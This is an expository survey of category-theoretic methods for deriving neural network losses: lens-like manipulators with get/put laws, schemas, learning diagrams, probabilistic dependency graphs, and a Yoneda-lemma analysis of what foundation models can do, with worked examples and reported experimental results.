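How much do the laws leave open? A small finite example gives an idea. (The calculation is not in the paper.) Suppose the attribute has $k$ values, and that for each value there are $n$ images, one for each state of everything else. Suppose also that get is exact and that put always returns one of these images. When put changes the value $a$ to a different value $b$, PutGet requires the result to be one of the $n$ images with value $b$. Undoability requires the change from $b$ back to $a$ to reverse the change from $a$ to $b$. The two changes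 therefore amount to a one-to-one matching between the images with value $a$ and those with value $b$, and there are $n!$ such matchings. GetPut settles the case in which the value stays the same. Since there are $k(k-1)/2$ pairs of values, and nothing connects the choices for different pairs, the number of possible put functions is

$$(n!)^{k(k-1)/2}.$$

PutPut does connect them. The change from $a$ to $c$ must agree with the change from $a$ to $b$ followed by the change from $b$ to $c$. Once we have matched the first value with each of the others, all the remaining matchings follow, so the number falls to

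$$(n!)^{k-1}.$$

We can check this by hand for three colours and two positions, left and right. For each pair of colours, red–green, green–blue and red–blue, the edit either keeps the position or flips it, which makes $2 \times 2 \times 2 = 8$ editors. PutPut requires the red–blue edit to flip exactly when one, but not both, of the other two edits does, so either no pair flips or exactly two do. There are three ways to choose two pairs, so four editors satisfy PutPut. Only one of these is the intended editor. Another satisfies every law but flips the position whenever a shape becomes green or stops being green.

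For an attribute with only two values, both formulas give $n!$. PutPut excludes no editors in this case because changing the value twice always restores the original. With ten remaining states there are $10! = 3{,}628{,}800$ editors, one of which leaves the remaining state unchanged. The case $k = n = 2$ corresponds to the earlier CycleGAN example with a circle, a square, red and green, and the formula gives the same two pairings, with or without PutPut.

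Real images don't form small, tidy sets, and neural networks compute continuous functions. Continuity rules out most of these matchings but not flips, which a discriminator can fail to detect here, as in a CycleGAN.

### Two theorems about strong manipulators

Fan and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, an optimal strong manipulator provides optimal generators for a CycleGAN. To see why, take summer and winter landscapes, and define

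$$G_0(x) = \mathrm{put}(x, \text{winter}), \qquad G_1(x) = \mathrm{put}(x, \text{summer}).$$

If $x$ is a summer image, then $G_1(G_0(x)) = \mathrm{put}(\mathrm{put}(x, \text{winter}), \text{summer})$. By PutPut this equals $\mathrm{put}(x, \text{summer})$, and by GetPut that equals $x$. Translating the image to winter and back therefore restores it, as a CycleGAN requires. Training against the discriminator pushes the translations to look real.

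The theorem also means that the manipulator doesn't remove CycleGAN's ambiguity. In the finite example with two values and equally common images, a perfect CycleGAN and a perfect strong manipulator can each use any of the $n!$ matchings.

Their other theorem relates put to probability. A classifier maps images to labels, and its Bayesian inverse takes a label and samples an image from the distribution of images with that label. Fan and colleagues prove that if a classifier's labels are balanced across the data, there is a strong manipulator whose put yields this inverse. For example, using put to write "green" into a random image produces a random image of a green shape.

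In the example with three colours and two positions, writing "green" into each of the six images produces each of the two green images three times, once from each original colour. If we choose among the six at random, each green image therefore comes up half the time, which is the correct probability. This is true for all eight editors, including those that flip the position, so a put can be a perfect Bayesian inverse and still change attributes it should preserve.

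### Coloured shapes

Fan and colleagues first tested the manipulator on synthetic images modelled on Spriteworld, a generator of simple scenes. Each image shows one circle, square or triangle in red, green or blue, and its position varies. They trained one get and put pair for shape and another for colour.

They also used specialisation to give put more structure. It runs an encoder, changes the code and then runs a decoder. In the version they call linear, the change consists of adding a vector that depends only on the desired value, so that

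$$\mathrm{put}(d, a) = \mathrm{dec}(\mathrm{enc}(d) + v_a).$$

This makes GetPut harder to satisfy exactly. When put is used to make a red square red, it still adds $v_{\text{red}}$, so the decoder has to produce the same picture from the shifted code as from the original. But it also makes training more stable, and adding part of a vector gives results between two values.

The code for each image consists of 32 numbers. The autoencoder and all the get and put pairs for this dataset have 644,130 parameters altogether. Training took 100,000 steps, each on a batch of 512 images. The loss was a weighted sum with these weights, shown next to those for the later experiment on faces:

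| Equation | Weight for shape and colour | Weight for faces |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoding | 100 | 10 |
| Undoability | 10 | 1 |
| Classify | 1 | 1 |
| PutGet | 1 | 1 |
| GetPut | 1 | 1 |
| PutPut | 1 | 1 |

Fan and colleagues write that manipulation without the stronger additions is enough in simple domains. Neither experiment tests that claim, because both losses include PutPut, one of those additions. The experiments do support the claim that the editors can work without a discriminator.

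In the pictures Fan and colleagues present, the editor changes one attribute of a shape, keeps the others and moves smoothly between values. It also handles an orange shape, although training included only red, green and blue ones. This is encouraging, but we can't tell from pictures how often an edit fails. An error rate would be especially informative here because the program that draws the images could also draw the correct result of every edit for comparison.

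### Attributes that make exact undoing impossible

The laws have no exact solution if there are more images with one value than with another. Fan and colleagues constructed such an attribute and named it blue-circleness, since it measures roughly how close a shape is to being a blue circle. Give each hue a colour score $c$ from 0 (red) to 1 (blue). Then

$$
\text{blue-circleness} =
\begin{cases}
\min(1,\; c + 0.6) & \text{for a circle}\\
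\min(0.8,\; \max(0.2,\; c)) & \text{for a square}\\
\max(0,\; c - 0.6) & \text{for a triangle.}
\end{cases}
$$

A red circle, for example, has a blue-circleness of 0.6, and a blue triangle has 0.4. Triangles with colour scores of 0, 0.3 and 0.6 all have a blue-circleness of 0. Suppose the editor is asked to change each of these three to 0.4. If size and position stay fixed, only two images have this value: a blue triangle, and a square with a colour score of 0.4. At least two of the three triangles must then turn into the same image, and nobody could tell from that image which triangle to restore.

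A CycleGAN in this situation may hide the missing information in the image. Fan and colleagues instead give put somewhere else to store it, an idea they take from a kind of lens that works in both directions. Their modified put has the type

$$\overline{\mathrm{put}}: D \times A \times C \to D \times C,$$

where $C$, called the complement, is a vector of eight numbers in this experiment. Each edit returns an image and a complement, and the next edit receives both. No equation tests the complement, so the network is free to record whatever it needs to undo the edit. In the example pictures, this editor changes blue-circleness successfully. The drawback is that someone who has only the edited image, without its complement, still can't recover the original.

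Limited storage also restricts the stack from the previous section. Fan and colleagues trained networks for push and pop on its equation, and their learned stack holds up to four shapes. No network could satisfy the equation for stacks of every height. Suppose the network can represent $m$ different stacks and there are at least two possible items. Push must then give a different result for each of at least $2m$ combinations of stack and item, so that pop can recover both, but only $m$ results are available. A trained stack therefore needs a maximum height, which the equation doesn't specify.

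### Smiling faces

Fan and colleagues ran a test on photographs from the CelebFaces Attributes dataset, using a label that records only whether the person is smiling. They again chose a linear put, with codes of 128 numbers and a total of 1,071,749 parameters. Training took 100,000 steps on batches of 64 photographs, which they randomly altered by a standard method to add variety.

The trained editor can adjust how much a person smiles, even though its training labels didn't include half a smile. CyberCat Institute explains that this follows from the linear put. Because the editor can only add vectors to codes, training has to arrange the codes of smiling and non-smiling faces so that adding a vector moves a face from one group to the other. Adding part of the vector then gives part of a smile.

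Graphs of the codes support this explanation. Fan and colleagues trained one autoencoder first and then fitted a linear classifier for smiles to its finished codes. They trained another together with the linear manipulator. For photographs kept out of training, they plotted how the codes were spread along the classifier's direction, and found that joint training encourages the codes for smiling and non-smiling faces to separate along a line. The plots measure only the codes, not the edited photographs.

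CyberCat Institute reports that the editor "learns to do exactly what we want". If that is right, the equations can't be the whole explanation. Smiling has only two values here, so PutPut doesn't exclude an editor that also mirrors the face, and neither does the linear put. Suppose the encoder uses one number for the smile and the others for the rest of the face, but stores the face's mirror image whenever the person is smiling, and the decoder reverses this. Adding a vector that changes only the smile number would then add a smile and mirror the face, and with a suitable decoder all the equations would hold.

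Such a decoder would have to switch abruptly from a face to its mirror image as the smile number changed. Neural networks compute continuous functions and probably learn gradual changes more easily, which may be why the trained editor didn't do this. If so, the architecture and gradient descent selected the intended editor from the many that the task allows. The equations can still be useful, but this would count against the strong form of the view that tasks determine behaviour.

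Fan and colleagues list one random seed each for the shapes and faces experiments, so it's hard to tell how reliably training selects the intended editor.

### Handwritten digits

On MNIST, a standard set of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits, the attribute is the digit itself. Fan and colleagues show six examples, each rewritten as all ten digits. The new digits keep some of the original's style, such as how thick, slanted or angular the strokes are. The researchers picked the six for their contrasting styles, not for the quality of the edits, which they describe as similar across the dataset.

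MNIST was also the dataset for their most careful measurement of a manipulator on images. It tests how much of a classifier's knowledge passes into put. The procedure has four steps:

1. Train a classifier on labelled digits.
2. Freeze it, use it as get, and train a put to go with it.
3. Discard the classifier, freeze put, and train a new get from random weights. The new get sees no labels, only the equations that connect it to put and a term that favours confident answers spread evenly over the digits.
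4. Measure the accuracy of the new get, then return to step 2 with it in place of the old classifier.

In practice, some accuracy is lost each round, though if put were a perfect Bayesian inverse, the process could continue for many rounds with little loss. For comparison, Fan and colleagues passed the classifier through a VAE, which learned to generate labelled images, and trained each new classifier on those images. The manipulator and the VAE each had about 300,000 parameters. The researchers repeated each method 20 times, and accuracy declined at about the same rate with both.

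This is good evidence that put approximates the Bayesian inverse about as well as a VAE of the same size does, but it doesn't show whether put preserves style. If put turned every left-slanting digit into a new digit that slants right, the new digits would still be correct examples of their kind, so a classifier could learn just as much from them. Likewise, all the editors in the finite example gave the same inverse, whether or not they flipped the position.

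Fan and colleagues also hoped put might improve a classifier. If put and get have different architectures, get might learn something from put's images that it wouldn't have learned from the same data on its own. They tried this with labels, without labels and with active learning, where the network helps choose which examples receive labels. Get didn't do significantly better than an ordinary classifier in any of these settings. Their explanation is that put approximates the inverse of get, so it adds little to what get already contains.

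### Sentences, and a collapse into copying

Changing the sentiment of a text while keeping its content is a similar problem to changing a smile. Fan and colleagues took an existing system, the Blind Generative Style Transformer (B-GST), and trained it further on 270,000 positive and 180,000 negative sentences from Yelp reviews. They used B-GST as put and a separate, frozen language model as get. The language model had been trained to recognise sentiment with 98 per cent accuracy.

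The experiment compared three ways of continuing the training: with B-GST's original objective, with only PutGet, GetPut and Undoability, and with all of these combined. BLEU and GLEU measure how much the wording of two texts overlaps. Overlap with the original sentence indicates how much of it the system kept, and overlap with a human rewrite indicates whether the system's changes were similar to a person's. The last column gives the percentage of outputs in which another classifier recognised the requested sentiment.

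| Training | GLEU | BLEU with original | BLEU with human rewrite | Requested sentiment (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 11.9 | 74.6 | 52.8 | 84.6 |
| Original objective | 11.4 | 74.9 | 52.5 | 85.7 |
| Manipulator equations | 11.7 | 74.4 | 52.6 | 84.1 |
| Both | 11.3 | 74.6 | 52.8 | 85.1 |
| Human rewrites | 100 | 58.2 | 100 | 67.6 |

The differences among the four versions of B-GST are not statistically significant, so adding the equations to a system that already worked made no measurable difference. Training on the equations alone didn't damage the system, which is mildly reassuring, but that run lasted only one more pass through the data, so the system had little time to drift from its starting point.

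In their introduction, Fan and colleagues cite this comparison as evidence that their approach doesn't depend on the architecture. It can't show that, because all four versions have the same architecture and differ only in their training. The image experiments are better evidence because they used different architectures, with convolutional networks for shapes and faces and plain layered networks for digits.

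A higher percentage in the last column doesn't necessarily mean a better edit. The classifier recognised the requested sentiment in only 67.6 per cent of the human rewrites, well below the percentage for any version of B-GST.

Fan and colleagues also tried to train a manipulator on film reviews from IMDB, with a put that generated its text one piece at a time. Training often produced a put that ignored the requested sentiment and returned the review unchanged. Copying satisfies GetPut, Undoability and PutPut and violates only PutGet. If the two sentiments are requested equally often during training, copying even satisfies PutGet half the time, because the review already has the requested sentiment. Fan and colleagues think the penalty from one part of the loss was too weak to move gradient descent away from this solution. They compare this to a problem with VAEs, whose decoders may learn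 to ignore the code when the data are highly structured, as text and video are.

Training ended with a copying editor even though the specification already excludes one, because copying violates PutGet. The flipping editor, by contrast, satisfies the equations, so excluding it would require a better specification. Changing the weights in the loss might help, but a task omits those weights by design. Training was also slow, because equations such as Undoability require put to generate one whole text before starting the next.

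### Size

The program for finding Nash equilibria in CyberCat Institute's *Neural Alchemy*, described in the previous section, shows that the approach can apply to problems without images or labels. The institute drew each player's strategy as a point in a triangle, or a higher-dimensional version of one, and the condition for an equilibrium as the players' points coming to rest. It also built an interface for trying different starting points. The program's limit on size isn't surprising, since a game with seven players and seven actions each has $7^7 = 823{,}543$ combinations of actions. In general, each player needs a payoff for each combination.

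Fan and colleagues present their experiments as proofs of concept and say that none of the systems is state of the art. They leave open whether their observations hold for larger models, other kinds of data and other tasks. Their largest image editor has about a million parameters and changes a single attribute with two values.

The face dataset would allow a more demanding test without new labels. It is also labelled for attributes such as glasses and hair colour, so one could train a separate classifier for each and count how often adding a smile changes any of them. Repeating this with many random seeds would show how often training on these equations produces the intended editor, and running the same test on a CycleGAN of the same size would provide a comparison.

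## Which other formalisms turn a diagram into a loss?

Five years before Fan and colleagues presented their smile editor, Bruno Gavranović used the same face dataset to train networks to add and remove glasses. His objective also included equations between composites of networks. He described the method in his thesis, *Compositional Deep Learning* (2019), and in a shorter paper, *Learning Functors using Gradient Descent* (2020). Researchers have since derived losses from diagrams in two other ways. In one, the arrows are still functions, but a program determines which paths to compare. In the other, the arrows are beliefs, and the loss measures how much they conflict.

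### Schemas with required equations

*Compositional Deep Learning* applies David Spivak's categorical account of databases to neural networks. A database schema lists types of record and the links between them, and it can require two chains of links to agree. For instance, a company may require every employee to belong to the same department as their manager. In Spivak's account, the schema is a category, and the stored data form a functor that assigns a set of records to each type and a function to each link. A database already contains these functions, whereas in machine learning we have the data and must learn the functions through training.

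The schema for a CycleGAN has two types, such as horses and zebras, an arrow in each direction, and the equations $g \circ f = \mathrm{id}$ and $f \circ g = \mathrm{id}$. If we ignore the equations, the paths along the arrows form the free category on the graph. An architecture is a functor from this category to Para, so it assigns a parametrised function to each arrow and the matching composite to each path. Fixing the weights gives a functor $H$ to ordinary functions.

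With random weights, $H$ almost certainly violates the equations, so the loss includes a penalty for each one. If the paths $p$ and $q$ both start at the type $A$ and have to agree, the penalty is

$$\mathbb{E}_{a}\big[\lVert H(p)(a) - H(q)(a) \rVert_1\big],$$

where $a$ ranges over the data for $A$ and the bars add up the absolute differences between coordinates. Each type also has a discriminator. The total loss is the sum of the adversarial losses plus $\gamma$ times the sum of the penalties, for some fixed weight $\gamma$. Gavranović leaves a categorical description of the adversarial part as an open problem.

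He argues that once the penalties reach zero, $H$ gives a functor on the category in which the required equations hold. Gradient descent has then learned a functor, hence the paper's title. But this is only true if we restrict the types to suitable data. For example, the trained two-weight autoencoder has zero penalty but still turns $(1, 3)$ into $(1, 1)$. The equation holds on the type of pairs whose two numbers agree, but not on the type of all pairs.

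### Adding and removing glasses

For the glasses, Gavranović kept the CycleGAN schema and changed the data. One type consists of pictures of people wearing glasses. The other consists of pairs $(a, z)$, where $a$ is a face without glasses and $z$ is a vector of 100 random numbers. The vector stands in for the glasses, since the dataset has no pictures of glasses alone. A network $c$ turns a pair into a picture, and a network $d$ turns a picture $w$ into a pair, with the equations

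$$d(c(a, z)) = (a, z), \qquad c(d(w)) = w.$$

The dataset contains more than 200,000 photographs, which can be divided into the two groups using only a label for glasses. As with any CycleGAN, training did not require matched pairs.

Apart from the training losses, Gavranović judged the results only by eye. In the pictures he shows, the glasses match the size and angle of the face, and the same vector produces similar glasses on different people. Removing glasses sometimes leaves a faint outline, the added glasses vary little, and training was unstable.

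The equations don't require a vector to produce the same glasses on everyone. Suppose there are two faces, two vectors and two kinds of glasses. Then $c$ can match the four pairs of face and vector to the four pictures in $4! = 24$ ways, each with an inverse $d$. Only four of the 24 preserve the face, and only two of those four also give both faces the same glasses for each vector. If the four pictures are equally common, the discriminators can't distinguish between the 24 ways. As with the smile editor, the equations alone can't explain the sensible results.

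This problem also arises in a simpler experiment in the thesis, where the networks combine a coloured circle with coloured stripes and then separate them. The networks could satisfy the equations by consistently swapping one colour for another, so Gavranović added another loss that favours keeping colours unchanged. In a third experiment, he applied the method not to images but to the input vectors of StyleGAN, a large pretrained generator of faces. Some networks learned to preserve the face and others to change the glasses, but none learned to do both.

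### Losses from parallel paths

The designer of a schema has to list the paths that should agree. Lary, Wilentz and colleagues (2025), in *Diagrammatic Learning*, leave this to a program. The user draws a graph in which the points are spaces and the arrows are datasets and models, and marks some of the points as sources of data. Each space $Y$ has a distance $d_Y$, which can be infinite, can be zero between different points and need not be the same in both directions. Such a space is called a Lawvere metric space. If two paths $f$ and $g$ lead from a finite set $X$ of data indices to the same space $Y$, they contribute

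$$\ell(f, g) = \sum_{x \in X} d_Y(f(x), g(x))$$

to the loss. The total loss is the sum over all such pairs of paths. Where the order of comparison matters, the user specifies which path comes first.

To find the paths, the program builds a matrix whose entries are the sets of arrows between each pair of points. It then multiplies the matrix by itself, joining paths end to end instead of multiplying numbers and taking unions instead of adding. The square of the matrix contains the paths of length two, the cube those of length three, and so on. If we draw an autoencoder with a single point for its data, the graph has a loop that paths can go round any number of times, so the loss has infinitely many terms. We can avoid this by drawing the input and output as separate points joined by an arrow that does nothing.

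Knowledge distillation is a good example because it needs two pairs of paths. It trains a small network, the student, to imitate a larger one, the teacher, while the student also learns from labelled data:

```
Paths that end in labels
  data ──> image ──> student ──> student's prediction
  data ────────────────────────> true label

Paths that end in class probabilities
  data ──> image ──> student ──> student's probabilities
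  data ──> image ──> teacher ──> teacher's probabilities
```

Suppose an image shows a cat, and the teacher gives probabilities of 0.7 for "cat", 0.25 for "dog" and 0.05 for "lorry". For the first pair of paths, let the loss be the negative logarithm of the probability that the student gives to the true label. For the second, let it be the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the student's probabilities from the teacher's. Two possible students then compare as follows:

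| Student's probabilities (cat, dog, lorry) | Loss from the label | Loss from the teacher |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.511 | 0.094 |
| 0.6, 0.35, 0.05 | 0.511 | 0.024 |

Both students have the same loss against the label, but the second is closer to the teacher because it gives "dog" a higher probability than "lorry". No student can reduce both losses to zero, because the label requires a probability of 1 for "cat" and the teacher requires 0.7. The best compromise depends on how we scale the two distances.

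Many common losses don't define a Lawvere metric space, which still requires the triangle inequality, meaning that a detour through a third point can't be shorter than the direct route. Squared distance violates this, since 0 and 2 are 4 apart but the detour through 1 has length $1 + 1 = 2$. The main theorem of Lary and colleagues doesn't depend on the triangle inequality. It shows that simplifying the data and the outputs consistently can't raise the loss, provided that the simplification never increases a distance between outputs. For example, suppose a classifier recognises digits and each error adds 1 to the loss. If we care only about whether a digit is odd or even, mistaking a 4 for an 8 no longer counts as an error, so the loss stays the same or falls.

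Users can also build large diagrams by gluing small ones together along the parts they share. This construction, called a colimit, generalises the union of overlapping sets. Lary and colleagues use it for few-shot learning, in which a classifier learns new classes from one or five examples of each. They draw a diagram for each classification task and glue the diagrams along a common encoder. The resulting loss trains each classifier on its own task and the encoder on all the tasks. The software also records where each small diagram sits in the large one, so users can easily freeze the encoder later and attach a new classifier.

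### Replications with learning diagrams

Lary and colleagues tested their software by rebuilding existing systems, with the aim of matching them rather than beating them. For distillation, they used CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, and compared their results with those of the official PyTorch tutorial. The scores are percentages of correct answers:

| Version | Teacher | Student trained alone | Distilled student |
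|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch tutorial | 74.72 | 70.50 | 70.81 |
| Learning diagram | 76.24 | 67.67 | 69.21 |

The distilled student finished 1.6 points behind the PyTorch tutorial's, but the student trained alone was 2.8 points behind. Distillation therefore added more in the learning diagram (1.54 points) than in the tutorial (0.31). With just one score for each model, we can't tell how much of this difference is due to chance.

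The few-shot results are also close to the originals. The learning diagram scored between 0.4 and 4.3 points lower in six of eight comparisons and slightly higher in the other two. With one example per class on the Mini-ImageNet dataset, for instance, it scored 58.13 against the original's 62.02.

Lary and colleagues also rebuilt an image-captioning system. To try a different image encoder, they only had to assign a different model to one arrow. Replacing the original encoder with a newer one raised the BLEU score on the Flickr8k dataset from 66.85 to 71.39, an improvement due to the encoder, not the notation.

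All this is evidence that the software turns diagrams into working training code. It tests usability rather than any new capability, and only partly, because Lary and colleagues hope that diagrams will save programmers work and prevent mistakes but didn't measure either. The theory covers only finite datasets and doesn't describe training on small batches. A diagram also can't directly describe a GAN, because all the models in it share a single loss.

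### Loss as a conflict between beliefs

The user of a learning diagram still has to choose a distance for each space where predictions are compared with targets. Richardson (2022), in *Loss as the Inconsistency of a Probabilistic Dependency Graph*, argues that this choice should follow from a model of the situation, because people can debate a model's accuracy, whereas they usually choose a loss by tradition or trial and error.

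A probabilistic dependency graph has variables as its points. An arrow $L$ from $X$ to $Y$ carries a conditional distribution $p_L(Y \mid X)$, which expresses a belief about $Y$ given $X$, and a number $\beta_L \geq 0$, which expresses the modeller's confidence in that belief. Unlike in most graphical models, the beliefs may contradict each other. To measure how far they do, take any joint distribution $\mu$ over all the variables and compute its incompatibility with the beliefs,

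$$\mathrm{Inc}(\mu) = \sum_{L:\, X \to Y} \beta_L\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mu}\Big[D\big(\mu(Y \mid x) \,\big\|\, p_L(Y \mid x)\big)\Big],$$

where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The inconsistency of the graph is the lowest incompatibility that any $\mu$ can achieve.

Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, follows from this definition in a few lines. Suppose we have a classifier $h(Y \mid X)$ and one labelled example $(x, y)$. The graph then contains three beliefs: that $X$ is certainly $x$, that $Y$ is certainly $y$, and that $h$ gives the probabilities of $Y$ given $X$. If $\mu$ gives any probability to other values, its divergence from one of the two certain beliefs is infinite. So $\mu$ must put all its probability on $(x, y)$, and those two beliefs then contribute nothing. The remaining term compares certainty about $y$ with the classifier's probabilities:

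$$1 \cdot \log \frac{1}{h(y \mid x)} = -\log h(y \mid x).$$

This is the cross-entropy for one example. A classifier that gives the correct label a probability of 0.6 has an inconsistency of 0.511, the same number as in the distillation example.

For a whole dataset, the graph contains the distribution of the data with infinite confidence. Its inconsistency is the average cross-entropy minus a constant that depends only on the data. This handles contradictory labels better than a task does. When the same image appeared three times with the labels 0, 0 and 1, no function could satisfy the task's equation, but a classifier that gives label 1 a probability of $\frac13$ matches the distribution of the labels exactly. Its cross-entropy and the constant are both 0.637, so the inconsistency is zero.

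Richardson obtains many other losses in the same way. Squared error appears, up to a constant factor, when the predictions and the labels both have Gaussian noise. The penalty behind weight decay comes from a Gaussian belief about the weights, and the penalty's strength equals the confidence in that belief. The loss of a VAE comes from its encoder, its decoder, the data and a belief that codes follow a standard distribution. The weight $\beta$, which the task in the earlier VAE example omitted, is the confidence in this belief.

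The graphs also give short proofs of inequalities between losses. Adding a belief cannot reduce the inconsistency, because it adds a non-negative term to the incompatibility of every $\mu$. Suppose a hidden variable $Z$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and produces the observation $x$ with probability 0.8 if it is 0 and 0.2 if it is 1. Then $x$ has probability 0.5, and the inconsistency between this model and the observation is $\log 2 \approx 0.693$. If we add a firm belief that both values of $Z$ are still equally likely after the observation, the inconsistency rises to 0.916. If we instead add the correct belief, that $Z = 0$ has probability 0.8, it stays at 0.693. VAE training relies on this inequality. The probability of an image is usually too hard to compute, so training minimises the larger quantity, with the encoder as the added belief.

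Most of these results recover losses that people already use, but Richardson also considers a case without a standard loss, where a predictor has to learn from partly corrupted data and an imperfect simulation. If the data and the simulation both give a label a probability of 0.8, minimising the inconsistency of the two sources and the predictor also gives 0.8, as it should. If we instead weight the loss on each data point by the simulation's probability for it, the best predictor gives the label a probability of $0.64/(0.64 + 0.04) \approx 0.94$, which is overconfident.

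The modeller still has to make a choice, but of confidences instead of a loss. The approach also works poorly in reverse, when the modeller starts with a loss and builds a diagram to produce it. Richardson can represent any non-negative cost as an inconsistency, but to recover the average cost he needs absolute (infinite) confidence in the distribution of outcomes. If two equally likely outcomes cost 0 and 2, the average cost is 1. With a confidence of 1, the inconsistency is only 0.566, because the best $\mu$ shifts probability towards the lower-cost outcome. He concludes that reverse-engineering a loss in this way can require questionable assumptions and lead to brittle models.

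### Resolving the conflict a part at a time

Computing the inconsistency can be very hard. *Inference for Probabilistic Dependency Graphs* (2023) proves that approximating a general version of it to high precision is at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula. In *Local Inconsistency Resolution* (2026), Samiei, Shakerinava and colleagues therefore work on one part of a graph at a time. At each step, their algorithm selects some beliefs to consider and some parameters to change, then follows the gradient to reduce the inconsistency of that part. Fixing a conflict in one place can create another elsewhere, so the method isn't guaranteed to succeed.

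There are three ways to reduce the classifier's $-\log h(y \mid x)$. Changing the weights is ordinary training, and changing $y$ is inference. Changing $x$ is similar to deep dreaming and produces an adversarial example, which is an input altered so that the network gives it a chosen label.

The algorithm can also train a GAN by alternating between the generator and the discriminator. But Samiei and colleagues have to give some beliefs a weight of $-1$, which they describe as disbelief, to recover the usual GAN loss. Adding a belief with a negative weight can reduce the inconsistency, so Richardson's proofs of inequalities no longer apply.

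Samiei and colleagues' most interesting result concerns GFlowNets, which build objects in steps and should produce each object with a probability proportional to its reward. A popular loss for them takes the probability of building an object by a particular sequence of steps, divides it by the probability that the reward and a backward model imply for that sequence, and squares the logarithm of the ratio. The dependency graph gives the same expression divided by the number of steps, so an error on a ten-step sequence counts half as much as an equal error on a five-step one. Both losses have the same perfect solutions, but Samiei and colleagues report that training converges better with the new one in what they describe as initial experiments. The derivation is less automatic than Richardson's derivation of cross-entropy, because it needs a special choice of weights to produce the square.

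### How the approaches compare with tasks

The approaches differ most in how much of the loss they include in the diagram. A task leaves out the distances and their weights. Schemas also leave them out of the diagram, but prescribe a formula for the loss. A learning diagram includes the distances. A dependency graph includes enough information to derive the loss, even when no perfect solution exists.

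| Approach | What the diagram contains | Where the loss comes from | What its developers proved | What they trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Pairs of composite processes, their input data and the parameters that may change | A chosen divergence for each equation, usually combined in a weighted sum | Some objectives refine others or are equivalent to them | Editors for shapes, digits, faces and text |
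| Schemas | Types, arrows for networks and required equations between paths | Absolute differences between paths, plus adversarial losses | A functor that satisfies the equations gives a unique functor on the category where they hold | Networks that add and remove glasses or coloured circles |
| Learning diagrams | Spaces with distances, datasets and models | Distances between all parallel paths that start at data | Consistent simplification can't raise the loss | Replications of captioning, distillation and few-shot learning |
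| Probabilistic dependency graphs | Variables, conditional distributions and confidences | The lowest incompatibility with any joint distribution | Many standard losses are special cases, and adding a belief can't reduce the inconsistency | GFlowNets with a reweighted loss |

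## What does a perfectly met pretraining objective let a model do?

With dependency graphs, schemas and tasks, the designer starts from a goal and turns it into a loss. Developers of large models usually start instead by pretraining a network on an objective that needs no labels, such as predicting the next word of a text. They then use the resulting foundation model for other jobs, such as counting words or answering questions. Even if pretraining succeeded perfectly, it isn't obvious which of those jobs the model could do.

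Yuan (2022) tries to answer this question with category theory in *On the Power of Foundation Models*. Yuan assumes unlimited data, computing power and model size, and zero error on the pretraining objective. The proofs require only zero error, so they also apply to a small dataset that a network can learn perfectly. The ICML 2023 version (Yuan, 2023) makes stronger claims than the current revision.

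### Texts, arrows and the Yoneda lemma

In Yuan's framework the data points are objects, and the pretraining objective determines the arrows between them. For next-word prediction, an arrow leads from one text to another if the second continues the first. Take the three texts "we drink", "we drink green" and "we drink green tea". Write $\mathrm{Hom}(P, X)$ for the set of arrows from $P$ to $X$. If we fix $P$ and let $X$ vary, we get a functor $\mathrm{Hom}(P, -)$ from texts to sets. This table gives the number of elements in each set:

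| | we drink | we drink green | we drink green tea |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\mathrm{Hom}(\text{we drink}, -)$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $\mathrm{Hom}(\text{we drink green}, -)$ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| $\mathrm{Hom}(\text{we drink green tea}, -)$ | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Yuan defines a downstream task as any functor $T$ from the category to sets. (Fan and colleagues use "task" differently, to mean an equation.) We can think of $T(X)$ as the set of answers for the input $X$. For each arrow from a text to its continuation, $T$ also gives a function from the text's answers to the continuation's answers. A downstream task is representable if it is isomorphic to one of the rows, which means that its sets can be matched one-to-one with the row's sets in a way that agrees with the functions on both sides.

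For example, suppose $T$ has no answers for "we drink" and two answers, A and B, for each of the longer texts. Suppose also that the arrow between the longer texts maps A to A and B to B. Then $T$ is not representable, because no row of the table contains a 2.

The Yoneda lemma relates every such $T$ to the rows. A natural transformation from $\mathrm{Hom}(P, -)$ to $T$ consists of one function for each object, all compatible with the arrows. By the lemma, these transformations correspond one-to-one to the elements of $T(P)$. In the example, a transformation from the middle row can send the single element at "we drink green" to either A or B, and the arrow then forces the same value at "we drink green tea". These two transformations match the two answers. There are no transformations from the top row, because it has an element at "we drink" and $T$ has none there to send it to.

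So anyone who knows the transformations from a text's row to $T$ can recover the answers for that text. The lemma also implies that two objects with isomorphic rows are isomorphic, so an object's relations to everything else determine it up to isomorphism. Yuan treats a perfect model's internal representation of a text as a code for the text's row.

### Prompting, fine-tuning and transfer

In prompting, the user leaves the model's weights alone and supplies a prompt $P$ along with the input $X$. By the Yoneda lemma, a fixed procedure could compute $T(X)$ if it received the downstream task $T$ itself. But the user can convey $T$ only through a prompt, and the procedure then computes $\mathrm{Hom}(P, X)$. Prompting solves the task if this answer is isomorphic to $T(X)$ for every input $X$. Yuan concludes that this is possible if and only if $T$ is representable, and that the best prompt is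 the object that represents $T$.

Fine-tuning adds a second network, which takes the first one's representations as input and trains on labelled examples. Yuan proves that this can solve every downstream task on the category, given enough data and computing power and a second network that learns perfectly. For the unrepresentable $T$, the second network must give no answer for the top row and both A and B for the other two, which it can do because the rows differ. Yuan regards this result as an upper limit, since the second network is usually small in practice.

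The third result concerns two categories, say $\mathcal{C}$ for texts and $\mathcal{B}$ for images. It makes two assumptions:

- A functor $F: \mathcal{C} \to \mathcal{B}$ assigns different images to different texts, and the arrows between two texts correspond exactly to the arrows between their images. Such a functor is a full embedding.
- A learned functor $\hat F$ takes the representation of each text to the representation of its image.

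If the pretraining objective is perfectly met, the functor $\hat F$ preserves all the relations among the texts, and each of its outputs represents an actual object in the image category. Yuan applies this to CLIP, a model that learns to match captions with images, to explain how systems based on it can depict an avocado chair that was not in their training data. Chaining such functors could also connect captions in another language to English and then to images, without images captioned in that language.

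However, the second assumption already covers the avocado chair, because it requires $\hat F$ to be correct for every text in the category, including texts that had no image in training. It doesn't explain why training on some pairs should make $\hat F$ correct on the others. Additional structure can sometimes do this, just as the swap constraint determined the two-weight map's output for an input outside its training data. Yuan mentions linear structure as a reason why a few samples may be enough, but the theorem doesn't use it.

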